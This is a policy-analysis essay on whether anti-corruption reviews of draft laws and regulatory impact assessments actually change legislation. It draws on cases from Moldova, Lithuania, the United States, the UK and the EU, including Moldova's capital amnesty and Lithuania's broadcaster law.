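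A single rate also doesn't show that Moldovan drafters have sometimes preferred easy repairs. In 2016, according to Ioniță and Savva's table, they removed about 79% of wording problems but 62% of problems with officials' powers. By 2020, the difference had disappeared, with rates of about 63% and 65%.

Drafters seem to have been less willing to remove risks involving money. In 2019, they removed about 10 of 38 risks that involved embezzlement, misuse of funds or assets, or fraud with foreign aid, compared with 63% of risk factors overall. In 2020, they removed about 13 of 29. These numbers are small, but leaving one such risk in a law could cost the public more than leaving in dozens of undefined terms.

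An acceptance rate for serious objections would be more informative than an overall rate. Lithuania's agency, STT, sorts its recommendations into critical, ordinary anti-corruption and other, and follows up the first two groups every two months. A recommendation is critical if the provision directly creates conditions for corruption, causes practical problems that harm the public interest, or unduly favours somebody. STT reports that 66% of its 461 observations on corruption risk factors in 2025 were critical. A label that covers two-thirds of the findings does little to separate the worst from the rest, but a separate acceptance rate for that group would still help.

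The rate also leaves out risky provisions that reviewers missed. Armenia's reviewers flagged 15 of 1,500 texts in 2011, so their rate would have been perfect if drafters had changed those 15, even if the other texts also contained risks.

Governments can make the problem worse by rewarding a high rate. South Korea's commission checks whether public institutions follow its recommendations, and the results count toward their performance evaluations. This gives institutions a good reason to take the commission seriously, but it may also encourage them to accept harmless recommendations quickly. Reviewers who want to look effective have a similar reason to make such recommendations.

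### The 2023 regional methodology

Nicolae wrote the regional guide partly because few governments knew whether their reviews changed anything. It is meant for Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, and proposes about 25 indicators. Some cover resources, such as staff and annual cost. Others cover how many drafts the reviewers examined, why they missed the rest, and how often lawmakers gave written reasons for refusing a recommendation. The last indicator would help distinguish considered refusals from silence, which count the same in an acceptance rate.

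The guide defines the acceptance rate as the percentage of all recommendations that lawmakers included in legislation. It follows Moldova in counting recommendations on rejected and withdrawn drafts as accepted. The definition does not mention pending drafts. Taken literally, it would leave them in the denominator, and Moldova's rate for 2020 would fall from 63% to about 21% (728 of 3,393). The guide uses a stricter rule for money saved, counting a dropped draft only if it failed because of a negative review. Applying that rule to the acceptance rate would make the rate more credible, but somebody would have to judge why each draft failed.

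The most ambitious indicator concerns the "criminogenic effect" of laws, meaning whether they make corruption easier. An agency would ask prosecutors how many corruption cases arose under laws it had reviewed in the past year, then compare laws whose drafters had followed its recommendations with those whose drafters had not. Nicolae also proposes case studies of corruption that a badly written law made possible, to check the accuracy of the original review.

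Bribery cases could test the reviewers' objections. If officials took bribes through clauses that reviewers had criticised and lawmakers had kept, the reviewers were probably right. If the bribes passed through clauses that no reviewer had mentioned, the cases would give a first idea of what share of risky clauses reviewers catch.

A year is too short, since corruption cases often take longer than that to reach a prosecutor. The comparison would also be uneven, because lawmakers may refuse advice most often on the bills with the most money at stake, which would attract more corruption anyway. Nicolae acknowledges that prosecutors may have to reorganise their statistics before anyone can link a case to a particular law. Under the guide, agencies can use only the indicators they can manage, so this one is likely to be among the first they drop.

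## What happens when lawmakers want the harmful provision?

When a draft law sets no deadline for issuing permits, a reviewer may raise the same objection whether the drafter forgot the deadline or left it out so that a colleague could take bribes for quick decisions. The careless drafter can easily agree to add one, but doing so would defeat the other drafter's purpose. Acceptance rates combine the two cases, and careless mistakes are probably far more common, so a review could have a respectable rate and still stop almost nobody who stood to gain from the omission.

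Moldova's cost estimates suggest that costly drafts can pass even when drafters remove most of the risk factors a review finds. For 2019 and 2020, Ioniță and Savva estimate that the failure of some drafts avoided 1.539 billion lei in costs, while drafts that served private interests and passed cost 2.54 billion, or 62% of the total. Drafters removed 63% of the risk factors the agency found in that period. The estimate covers only selected drafts with usable data, and a single large deal could change the total. Some of the failed drafts would probably have failed without a review, so reviews probably prevented less than the remaining 38%.

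### Moldova's capital amnesty

In December 2016, Moldova's ruling coalition proposed two linked bills that would let people legalise hidden wealth. One set out the amnesty. The other would have barred the National Integrity Authority from checking the amnestied wealth, according to the Legal Resources Center of Moldova (2016), a legal advocacy group. That provision was almost certainly deliberate. A corruption-proofing report, summarised by the Global Anticorruption Blog, found that the amnesty would let people register property in somebody else's name and would cancel fines for unpaid taxes and insurance contributions on very generous terms.

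The coalition dropped the plan after harsh criticism from civil society and most foreign donors, according to *Opinion on a series of controversial initiatives of the Moldovan government* (Lupusor and Gribincea, 2018). Moldova counts every objection to a withdrawn draft as accepted, so by that measure the review succeeded completely.

The amnesty returned nineteen months later in a new bill, which its sponsors registered on 24 July 2018. Parliament passed it within three days, taking both readings together. Anyone hiding assets could legalise them for 3% of their declared value, when income tax rates were 7% and 18%, and the state would not prosecute them for tax evasion on those assets. The package also included close versions of both features in the earlier report. It let people legalise assets officially held in another person's name, and it cancelled fines for taxpayers who paid off their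 debts.

Lupusor and Gribincea complain that the government produced no impact assessment and did not really consult anyone, but they do not mention a corruption review. The official agency has three days to complete an urgent review, so even a prompt report would have reached deputies at about the time they voted. The World Bank (2018) warned that the package could undermine Moldova's commitment to fighting corruption. The US Embassy was blunter, telling Moldovans that the law "legitimizes theft and corruption", in the words of IPN's *U.S. Embassy*.

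The government pointed out that the law excluded ministers, deputies, judges, prosecutors and several other groups, and that banks still had to apply their money-laundering checks. Prime Minister Pavel Filip called it much tougher than similar laws in many European countries and the United States, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan PM states law on voluntary declaration of property* (2018). Lupusor and Gribincea replied that a corrupt official could get round the exclusion by having a relative declare the assets and hand them back later.

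Few people seem to have used the amnesty. The figures in Monitorul Fiscal (2019), the tax service's periodical, include declared cash of about $358,000 and €435,000, far less dirty money than Lupusor and Gribincea had feared would enter the banks. They may have overestimated the demand, or the outcry, the bank checks and the duty to pass the results to the anti-money-laundering service may have frightened people off. Tatiana Smeșnaia reports that in November 2018 Parliament doubled the charge on cash to 6% and gave people more time to declare other assets. The first review may have helped delay the law, but the second version kept the features that the review had objected to.

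### Bank supervisors and a compromised reviewer

Moldova's parliament rejected the objection of CAPC, the non-governmental reviewer, outright when it shielded bank supervisors from liability. This clause was less clearly harmful than the amnesty. A supervisor who fears a personal lawsuit may hesitate to close a failing bank, which was a danger during Moldova's banking crisis. But the clause could also protect a supervisor who had been bribed to ignore wrongdoing. Reasonable lawmakers could have heard CAPC's objection and still voted for the law.

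A more troubling Moldovan case involves the official anti-corruption agency, which reviews every draft law for corruption risks. The country's Independent Anticorruption Advisory Committee, an expert body, reported that the agency's head and the chair of a parliamentary committee had helped pass a law allowing the suspension of decisions by the financial intelligence unit, which tracks suspicious payments. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, the Advisory Committee concluded that the reviews had helped catch petty corruption while provisions serving powerful interests got through.

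### Lithuania's vetoes

In Lithuania, the reviewer has been able to take rejected recommendations to the president. Drafting bodies dismissed the Special Investigation Service's recommendations on three draft laws, one of which would have exempted political parties from public procurement rules. The Service took its concerns to the president, who vetoed all three and sent them back to parliament, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. The president vetoed and returned a law to build a metro in Vilnius, which may have been one of the three. The Service had found that the law allowed certain companies to form a partnership and so avoid competing for the work.

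These are the best examples of a review affecting a provision that somebody clearly wanted. Parties had an obvious interest in escaping procurement rules, and no rewording would have satisfied both them and the reviewer. The outcome changed because a second institution could stop the law and did not need to keep the parliamentary majority happy. A Lithuanian veto is not final, though, because parliament can pass the law again if more than half of its 141 members vote for it. The blog does not report what parliament did with the three laws afterwards.

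### The public broadcaster

A president who agrees with the majority, or expects to lose, may sign. In late 2025 Lithuania's ruling coalition wanted to make it easier to dismiss the director general of LRT, the public broadcaster. The existing law required at least eight of the twelve members of LRT's council to support dismissal in an open vote, for a reason based on the public interest. The amendments passed their first reading by 76 votes to 50 under a fast-track procedure, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania* (2025).

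The Service published its assessment after that vote. *Lithuania’s anti-corruption agency warns proposed LRT law could threaten transparency* (Vingilis, 2025), an article on LRT's own news site, reports two main objections to the text. The Service said that a secret ballot would hide conflicts of interest among council members, and that the law looked aimed at one person because it would take effect during the serving director's term. It also objected to the fast-track procedure, under which parliament had not asked the government or other institutions for their opinions.

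More than 10,000 people protested, and a cross-party working group prepared a new text. According to Bondarev's *Amendments to Lithuanian National Radio and Television Law* (2026), parliament passed it in June 2026 by 77 votes to one after the opposition walked out, and the president signed it ten days later. The table compares the two versions.

| Point | Bill of December 2025 | Reported objection by the Service | Law of June 2026 |
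|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to dismiss | 7 of 12 | None | Two-thirds of the council |
| Ballot | Secret | Yes | Open or secret, as the council chooses |
| Serving director | Covered | Yes | Covered |
| Grounds for dismissal | Unapproved annual report or poor performance | None | Exceptional cases only |

The Service got little or nothing on both of its specific objections to the text. The improvements came on points that others had pressed. LRT (2026) reported that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had recommended keeping a high threshold for dismissal. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How to reform a public broadcaster without capturing it* (2026) gives part of the credit to the protests. In ECPMF's *Open letter to Lithuanian authorities to address remaining concerns over LRT law* (2026), media organisations that still opposed the law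 called it a meaningful improvement on earlier drafts. The Service's warning may have strengthened the protesters' case, but its influence cannot be separated from theirs.

In September 2026, the council prepared to consider an alleged serious breach by the serving director, and opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to speed up its review of the law, according to Daily Baltic's *Lawmakers ask Lithuania’s Constitutional Court to expedite LRT law case* (2026). Lrytas' *Konstituciniame Teisme* (2026) reported on 23 September that the court had agreed to hear the case urgently. The allegation may be well founded, so the timing does not prove that the coalition wrote the law to remove her.

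### Ways around the review

The simplest way for lawmakers to avoid an expected objection is to skip the review, as Moldovan ministries did with 239 government decisions in 2019 and 2020. The finance ministry did so most often in both years. At least three of the unreviewed decisions in 2019 used a constitutional shortcut in which the government "takes responsibility" for a bill, which then becomes law unless parliament votes the government out. One such bill concerned land for a customs terminal and another the prosecution service. In those cases, skipping one review could leave both the decision and the law unexamined.

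Among bills on parliament's website, the share that were not reviewed fell from 14% in 2019 (26 of 186) to 4% in 2020 (15 bills), while the share of unreviewed government decisions rose to 30%. So the pandemic did not make evasion inevitable, but the improvement for bills may have made little difference to someone who could use a government decision instead.

A government can also write an exemption into the rules. Kazakhstan exempted draft laws and decrees written by the president, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. The blog's acceptance rate of about 60% for 2012–2014 therefore excludes drafts by the country's most powerful politician. Armenia took a milder approach and reviewed the drafts, but did not require the agency that wrote them to respond.

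Lawmakers can weaken a review by passing a law quickly, even where the review formally takes place. Moldova's parliament passed 105 laws in emergency mode between April 2023 and September 2024, or about six a month, according to CAPC (2026). GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption monitoring body, criticised the practice because it had reduced consultation to a formality. Some of those laws were surely urgent, but a procedure used this often also gives lawmakers a convenient way to pass a law that would not survive a month of public discussion.

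The 2018 amnesty moved quickly and was bundled with measures that cut income tax to a flat 12% and reduced employers' social contributions. Lupusor and Gribincea estimated that the package would raise real net wages by about 11%, so a deputy who opposed the amnesty risked looking like an opponent of higher pay. The Legal Resources Center of Moldova's *Tax reform* (2018) accused the government of using popular tax changes, some of them long awaited by businesses, to disguise the amnesty. Many careful readers still found the provision, and the main effect of bundling is to make a provision harder to vote against even when everybody has noticed it.

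### What a refused objection is still worth

Supporters of corruption proofing can accept most of this and still argue that a published objection gives other people something to use. The Lithuanian president had a legal analysis ready when deciding on the vetoes, and journalists could quote an official agency on the secret ballot without relying on the broadcaster's own staff. The Global Anticorruption Blog adds that publicity makes it harder for a government to surprise the public with a law, and that reviewers build up expertise over time. Drafters who expect a review probably fix careless mistakes in advance, but those who want a particular clause may learn only to hide it better.

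When lawmakers want a harmful provision, a review's effect depends largely on whether the reviewer reports before the vote and whether somebody outside the majority has power or an audience. Both conditions held for the Lithuanian vetoes. The 2018 amnesty became law so quickly that foreign donors objected publicly only after the vote.

Critics argue that the reviews take too much work for what they prevent. Moldova's Advisory Committee found that eight staff members reviewed drafts, and that each worked on about 92 reports and 59 opinions in 2021. It wanted the justice ministry to take over the task so that the anti-corruption agency could concentrate on investigations. One of the committee's authors later said that enthusiasts may have overstated the reviews' impact, but that the country should keep them. The two positions are compatible, since the reviews would continue under the ministry.

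The complaint that an official clearance can shield a bad law is harder to answer, and Moldova's amnesty shows how useful such a clearance can be to a law's supporters. After the vote, Moldovan media reported that an expert from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering committee, had assessed the law positively. In the Council of Europe's *Moldova*, the committee stated that nobody had consulted it, or any expert acting for it, at any stage. A real clearance from an overworked reviewer who had three days would be much harder to dispute than a false one.

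### Has corruption fallen?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing corruption under reviewed laws with corruption under similar unreviewed laws. Kotchegura (2018), in *Preventing Corruption Risk in Legislation*, studied only how far Russia, Moldova and Kazakhstan had put the reviews into practice and what problems they met.

*What works in anti-corruption*, the broadest recent survey, covers 55 studies published between 2021 and 2025. It comes from U4, a Norwegian research centre that advises aid agencies. Twenty studies found that a measure clearly reduced corruption, 29 found that it did so only under certain conditions, and six found no significant effect or a harmful one. Corruption proofing is not one of the survey's categories, and U4 lists risk assessment as a gap. The survey is not presented as exhaustive, so it may omit relevant studies.

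The closest category, limiting officials' discretion, contains two studies. One found a clear reduction in corruption, and the other found a reduction only under certain conditions. Two studies are very little evidence, but they give some support to the reviewers' favourite recommendation, to limit discretion. They do not show that a reviewer's comment on a draft reduces discretion in practice.

Corruption perception scores cannot show whether the reviews work, because they measure too much else. Moldova ranked 122nd of 180 countries in the Corruption Perceptions Index for 2017, eleven years after it made the reviews compulsory, but the index combines the opinions of experts and businesspeople about a whole public sector, including police, courts and procurement. Moldova's bank fraud, which cost about 13% of GDP, would have outweighed any benefit to its score from better-drafted permit rules.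 A review that exposes a corrupt bill may even lower a country's score.

Comparing countries does not help much either. Among those that require corruption proofing, Lithuania, Latvia and South Korea score well, while Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan score badly. The difference probably reflects how seriously each government took corruption to begin with. Moldova's 239 unreviewed decisions are a poor comparison group because ministries chose which ones to leave out, and they may have chosen the riskiest.

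A lottery would give a fairer test. An agency that cannot fully review every ministerial regulation could choose at random which ones to review, then compare complaints, audit findings and prosecutions under the two groups several years later. Drafters would have to learn the result only after submitting their text, or anyone with a harmful provision to hide would wait for a regulation that had not been drawn. But the test would mostly show whether reviews reduce risks that come from carelessness, because laws like the amnesty are too rare and too different from one another to compare in groups.

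## Does regulatory impact assessment improve laws?

Researchers have studied regulatory impact assessment (RIA) for much longer than corruption proofing, largely because the United States began early. An order that President Reagan issued in 1981, and his successors kept, required agencies under the president's control to weigh the costs and benefits of their major new rules. By 2015 all 34 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported having some form of RIA, according to the World Bank study *Giving Sisyphus a Helping Hand* (Ladegaard, Lundkvist and Kamkhaji, 2018). The evidence is fairly firm on what assessments contain, weaker on whether their predictions come true, and thin on whether they change what governments decide.

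### From problem to published assessment

Officials first describe the problem and its size. They list the options, including doing nothing and, where possible, an approach that needs no new rule. For each option, they estimate the costs and benefits and consult the people affected. Finally, they choose an option and publish the assessment, ideally with a plan for checking the results later.

*Improving the Quality of Regulatory Impact Assessments in the UK* (Jacobs, 2005) describes the British process. A department wrote an initial assessment as soon as it had a policy idea, and a fuller one for a public consultation that lasted at least 12 weeks. After the consultation, it wrote a final version, which the minister signed to confirm that the benefits justified the costs.

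An invented example shows how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose faulty boilers in rented homes poison tenants with carbon monoxide, and an alarm in every home would prevent £60 million of harm a year. The government could require landlords to fit alarms, which would cost them £20 million a year if they all complied, plus £4 million for inspections. Or it could pay heating engineers £27 million a year to fit alarms during routine visits, which would reach 90% of homes.

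| Option | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Require alarms, all landlords comply | £60m | £24m | £36m |
| Require alarms, 60% comply | £36m | £16m | £20m |
| Pay engineers to fit alarms | £54m | £27m | £27m |

The legal requirement is the better option if every landlord complies, but the engineers are better if compliance falls below about 78%. An official whose minister has already promised a law can assume full compliance and produce an assessment that supports the promise without any arithmetic error. A better assessment would state the 78% threshold and explain why compliance is likely to be above or below it. Real agencies do make this mistake. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) cites research suggesting that agencies overestimate benefits when they assume that all firms will obey.

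### What assessments contain

British departments produced the required assessment in 96% of cases, according to a December 2004 Cabinet Office figure that Jacobs cites. He found that the quality of the assessments and departments' use of the results varied greatly.

The British Chambers of Commerce, a business lobby, examined 200 assessments from this period. Departments claimed to have consulted in 84% of them but recorded whom they had consulted in only 38%. They considered not regulating in only 11%. They quantified every option in 44% of the assessments, only their preferred option in 31%, and nothing in the rest. A lobby against red tape has an interest in finding fault, and the Cabinet Office replied that the examples were out of date, though it did not deny the weaknesses. Most of these figures are simple counts that others could repeat. They suggest that ministers could not use more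 than half of the assessments to compare the options in money.

Scorecard studies do the same kind of counting more systematically. Researchers list what a good assessment should include, then check each document against the list. Hahn and Tetlock compare two such studies, Hahn and Dudley's of 74 American analyses of environmental rules and Renda's of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments.

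| Item in the assessment | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of total costs | 65% | 19% |
| Best estimate of total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| Best estimate of net benefits | 12% | 13% |
| Range for net benefits | 20% | 4% |

The studies used different scorers and standards, so the gap between the two columns is only a rough guide. The low figures for net benefits matter more, since comparing costs with benefits is the main purpose of an impact assessment. Some benefits are hard to price, but this does not explain every omission. Of 60 American analyses that priced some costs and considered an alternative, 11 left out at least some of the alternative's costs, although the Environmental Protection Agency had already built the models to calculate them. Two others counted the lives a rule would save but did not multiply them by the standard value economists use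 for a life.

Scorecards can also overrate assessments. British templates have included ready-made statements such as "has no effect on race equality", and a scorer who accepts every tick measures only whether somebody filled in the form. Scorers reviewed 477 British and 296 Commission assessments from 2005 to 2010, giving credit for a tick only if the assessment backed it with evidence or a plausible reason. Even under that stricter rule, consultation and economic analysis became steadily broader over the period.

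The quality of American analyses changed less. The average analysis contained 30.0 of the 76 items on Hahn and Dudley's scorecard up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, in which nine researchers rated one year's major proposals from 0 to 5 on each criterion, found somewhat better quality than earlier scorecards had. The average was still not high, and there was a large gap between the best and worst analyses.

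### Do the predictions come true?

A complete assessment can still be wrong. In 2000, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared the costs that American regulators had predicted with independent findings made after the rules took effect, and found that the predictions were often too high. According to Radaelli and De Francesco, the main explanation is that firms found cheaper technology that the regulators had not foreseen. They say the study covered 25 rules, while Hahn and Tetlock say it covered 28.

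In 2005, the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules for the president, looked at 47 rules and found that regulators had overestimated benefits much more often than they had underestimated them. Their errors on costs were closer to balanced. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde in workplaces, the predicted benefits were at least ten times the actual benefits and the predicted costs were double the actual costs, so the benefit per dollar spent was at most a fifth of what regulators had predicted. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, the predicted benefits were about right but the predicted costs were 20 times the actual costs, an error that could have led the government to reject a good rule.

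The 47 rules were not a random sample, so they do not show that regulators usually exaggerate benefits. Hahn and Tetlock report that small changes in the set of rules can drastically change the result. Agencies have little interest in checking their old predictions, and academics tend to choose rules likely to yield a publishable finding. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, surveyed evidence on the economic merit of past federal rules and found only five with suitable retrospective analysis, all from the road safety agency. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*, which appeared almost a decade after Hahn and Tetlock's article, repeats their complaint that such checks are rare.

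Rough predictions may still be good enough to separate the best rules from the worst. A 1993 American rule on childproof cigarette lighters was expected to cost about $100,000 for each life saved, and a 1991 rule on solid waste more than $100 billion. Even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of 20, the lighter rule would still cost less per life saved. If governments acted on even crude analysis, such extremes should have become rarer, but the spread in cost per life saved was wider in the 19 years after 1986 than in the 19 years before.

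### Do they change decisions?

Farrow's statistical study, published in 2000, is one of the few attempts to measure influence directly. He examined 69 rules that American agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991 and found that the rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the adopted ones. The final rules were no more cost-effective than the proposals, and their cost-effectiveness did not improve over time. Radaelli and De Francesco add that the type of rule and the budgets of the trade groups opposing it predicted rejection better than cost per life saved did. Farrow's sample is small, and it leaves out any idea that an agency dropped before formally proposing it.

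Later figures support the same conclusion. Hahn and Tetlock examined 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had priced substantial costs and benefits. By the agencies' own estimates, 14 probably had costs greater than their benefits. Some of the 14 may have had benefits that nobody could price, but a poor assessment clearly did not stop a rule from being issued. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, similarly concludes that the analysis requirements have neither halted regulation nor made it more efficient.

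Supporters have compared rules over time. Officials from the George W. Bush administration calculated that the benefits of major rules were about 13 times their costs in its first 44 months, compared with about five times in the previous nine years. Hahn and Tetlock think this proves little. The ratio leaves out rules whose benefits were not priced, and those rules cost more than $3 billion in 2003 and 2004 alone. It also counts in the administration's favor a very successful 2004 rule on diesel engines that was based on air quality standards from 1997.

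Comparing agencies would also make it hard to isolate the effect of benefit–cost analysis. American presidents have not usually required it of independent agencies, but those agencies regulate different things from the agencies that must do it, so a difference in results could come from what they regulate rather than from the analysis.

The better evidence of influence comes from individual cases, above all lead in petrol. The Reagan administration took office intending to scrap a rule that phased lead out. Analysts then found that tightening the rule would cost less than $2 billion over four years and prevent more than $18 billion in medical costs, lost wages and deaths linked to adults' blood pressure. The government adopted a much tougher rule. The analysts also estimated that refiners could save another $200 million if allowed to bank early reductions for later use. Christopher DeMuth,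 who led the review, said the analysis had persuaded everyone that lead did far more harm than they had thought.

Most successes are smaller. Morgenstern asked economists who had worked on 12 environmental rules what their analysis had achieved, and they reported lower costs in all 12 cases and higher benefits in five. They were judging their own work, so they probably overstated its effects. Some acknowledged that the analysis helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, without changing how officials saw the problem. This seems the most likely general effect. A minor adjustment to an expensive rule can be worth a lot of money, but analysis that only settles details will seldom stop a rule that should never have been made.

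### How an assessment becomes a formality

The people who write an assessment usually work for the minister who wants the law. The British Chambers of Commerce complained that civil servants had no career or financial reason to delay or challenge their minister's policy. Ministers may not want the advice. Ladegaard and colleagues cite a 2012 finding from Australia and New Zealand that no minister consulted about major projects considered impact assessments relevant to their decisions.

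Slovakia's rules, which took full effect in 2010, let ministries comply without analysing a draft law's effects. A ministry ticked a box for positive, negative or no impact in each of five areas, such as the budget and the environment. It had to analyse an area further only if it ticked an impact, and it did not have to give evidence for ticking "no impact". The form also did not require a comparison with other options. In most years, ministries reported no impact in any area for more than 40% of drafts.

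The exception was 2011, when the figure fell to about 30% and officials quantified costs and benefits more often than before. That year they had to answer detailed standard questions and submit most assessments for an early check. The government made the early check voluntary in 2012, and the share of drafts that went through it fell from 72% to about 10%. After that, outside readers saw most assessments only once the law had been drafted. The standard questions had improved the assessments, but ministries quickly gave up the early check, the one step that might have allowed an assessment to change the policy.

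The European Commission sometimes skips impact assessments when it is in a hurry. In 2025 it presented ten "omnibus" packages to simplify EU law. RegWatchEurope, a network of national scrutiny bodies, studied the first six, which changed more than 50 existing laws, and found that none had a Commission impact assessment. The other documents mostly estimated how much paperwork firms would save, which is like counting the landlords' £24 million in the example above but not the tenants' £60 million.

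The OECD's *Foundations and general trends in better regulation* (2025) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, do not typically assess the impact of their amendments to Commission proposals. Only 10 of the 27 EU member states have figures on whether their officials comply with the rules on regulatory impact assessment.

More than 80% of OECD members now use impact assessment systematically. But the OECD's *Strengthening regulatory quality for people, the planet and prosperity* (2025), the opening chapter of its latest regulatory policy outlook, concludes that progress has been stagnating and that governments often follow good practice in a "box-checking approach" with too little attention to results. This criticism carries some weight because the OECD has promoted these practices for decades. The OECD's indicators cannot show whether laws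 have improved because, as the OECD (2025) states, they do not measure the quality of the regulations themselves. Another OECD report, approved in May 2026, finds that governments do not always make full use of these tools and sometimes find them too costly and rigid.

### Sixty reforms in developing countries

Ladegaard and colleagues counted 60 attempts by developing countries to introduce RIA between 2001 and 2016, all with foreign support. Three were too recent to judge. Two years after launch, only 20 of the other 57 had led to a working system, which the study defined as one that regularly produced and published assessments.

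Better-designed reforms succeeded much more often. The researchers scored each reform from 0 to 6 on good practices such as written guidelines, consultation and training. By their count, 18 of the 38 reforms that scored at least 3.5 produced a working system, compared with 2 of the 19 that scored lower. Among the 38, the working systems differed most from the failures in how often they had a legal rule that made RIA part of lawmaking and a body to oversee it. Training made little difference, since the failed reforms had nearly as much of it.

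Uganda's experience helps to explain why. The president endorsed the reform, British aid paid for it, and trainers taught about 300 officials and business representatives. The template followed Britain's, which was among the most demanding in the world. In 2005 responsibility passed to the trade ministry, whose unit had a chairman and two desk officers. Supporters drafted a cabinet memorandum to make assessments compulsory, but the cabinet never discussed it. British funding ended in January 2007 and the system lapsed, though Uganda later restarted it.

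Botswana's trade ministry received the final RIA proposals in mid-August 2014, two months before an election, when it was already busy with quicker reforms to business licensing. It did not send the proposals to the cabinet, and the next minister did not pursue them. In Kenya, unrest after the 2007 election and negotiations over a new constitution occupied politicians, and no law ever required ministries to do an assessment.

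A government that means to use RIA is more likely both to pass the legal rule and to keep using RIA, so the rule may be partly a sign of commitment rather than a cause of success. Cambodia counts as a success although its system was still voluntary. Thirteen of its 20 ministries had joined, and they had completed 29 assessments since 2012. But foreign donors were still paying for part of the work, and Cambodian officials named secure funding as one of their main worries.

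The count of 20 successes probably overstates how many of the systems were useful. It includes Armenia, whose system Ladegaard and colleagues describe as more of a bureaucratic hurdle than a help, and Moldova, where corruption reviewers found in 2014 that hardly any drafts contained the assessment they needed. But two years is a short time, and some countries that failed the test may have succeeded later.

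### Effects that leave no record

Supporters reply that assessments, like corruption reviews, may help most by leading officials to drop bad ideas before anyone can count them. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrence could be the most important function of economic analysis, but they offer no estimate because the data do not exist.

Hahn and Tetlock cite an account that credits economic analysis with helping stop the American supersonic airliner under President Nixon. One of the two also worked on the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and saw analysts help remove impossible or extremely expensive controls on toxic emissions. Both accounts are recollections by people who believe in the method, and in the second, analysts helped change a bill that still went ahead.

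Britain could have tested the claim, since its departments were supposed to write an initial assessment for every new idea. But Jacobs reports that nobody recorded how many ideas departments dropped after that stage, or how many they replaced with something other than a law. Such a record would show whether departments ever dropped ideas, though not why. Deterrence seems unlikely in a system like Slovakia's, where an official could tick "no impact" and proceed.

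The claim that assessments help a law's opponents has more support. A published estimate gives outsiders figures to challenge, and consultation gives them time to do it. *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking*, a thesis with case studies on chemicals, air quality, packaging and data retention, argues that national institutions, advisory bodies and private groups take part in the assessment process alongside lawmakers. Radaelli and De Francesco report a study of 40 American rules in which agencies changed their proposals to suit the interest groups that had commented. That shows that comments can influence rules, but not that the assessments made the comments more persuasive.

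The British Chambers of Commerce used the government's assessments in this way. Judging by its figures, about three in ten were unavailable to it, which would have limited any opponent. Well-organised groups also gain the most from publication, because reading a long economic document takes time and expertise. The tenants in the alarm example would probably not read the assessment, but the landlords' association would.

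Even a small chance of a large gain can justify the expense of analysing a rule. Hahn and Tetlock put the cost of analysing and reviewing a major American rule at about $720,000, or roughly $72 million a year for 100 rules. The lowest estimate of the net benefit from the tougher lead standard, $4 billion, would pay for about 55 years of that work. This assumes the analysis produced the whole benefit, but even a tenth of it would pay for more than five years. The argument holds only where officials do the analysis before the minister decides, and where somebody with power is willing to be persuaded by it.

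## Does an independent scrutiny body make impact assessment work?

Officials who assess their own minister's policy have little reason to find fault with it. Some governments have therefore set up a scrutiny body, an office that checks impact assessments written by others and may send them back. The best known are the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the United States, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, and Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC). All three are separate from the officials whose work they check, but each depends on the government or institution it scrutinises. The consequences of their objections differ considerably.

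### What each body can stop

OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. The president nominates OIRA's head, and the Senate must consent. Under President Clinton's 1993 order, agencies must send OIRA every significant draft rule with its analysis, and may not publish the rule until OIRA has finished its review. The review should take at most 90 days, but the order allows extensions. OIRA can return a draft with written reasons or press the agency to change the rule itself. The order covers agencies' regulations but not bills in Congress.

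The Commission set up the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015 and appoints its members, some from its own staff and some from outside. The Board reads a draft impact assessment before the proposal reaches the commissioners and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department normally has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*, for example, is the Board's second opinion on new disclosure rules for investment funds, and it is "positive with reservations". If the Board rejects the second version too, the Commission's political leaders can still go ahead with the proposal.

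The members of the Regulatory Policy Committee are economists and generalists from business and academia, whom the government appoints through open competition. They rate an assessment green or red, and red means "not fit for purpose". In February 2026 they gave a red rating to the housing ministry's assessment of a new quality standard for rented homes. Their *RPC opinion Decent Homes Standard impact assessment* (2026) covers only the evidence, not the policy itself. The committee is advisory, so a minister may proceed despite a red rating.

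| | OIRA | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | President, with the Senate's consent (head only) | European Commission | UK government, by open competition |
| What it examines | The draft rule and its analysis | The draft impact assessment | The evidence for the policy |
| Effect of an objection | Agency cannot publish the rule | Draft normally goes back, but commissioners can override | None in law |
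| What it publishes | Log of reviews, return letters | Opinions, yearly report | Opinions, ratings, a list of late cases |
| Position in late 2026 | Covers most independent agencies since February 2025 | No pass or fail on lesser or urgent proposals since April 2026 | Still working after the government considered abolishing it |

### How many drafts fail

In its early years, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected between a quarter and a half of first drafts, and most of the rejected drafts passed at the second attempt. The number of drafts has varied widely since. The *RSB Annual Report 2023* covers 50 impact assessments and 8 evaluations, which look back at laws already in force. In 2024, an election year, the Board reviewed only three impact assessments and declined to draw conclusions from them, according to the Council of the EU's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026).

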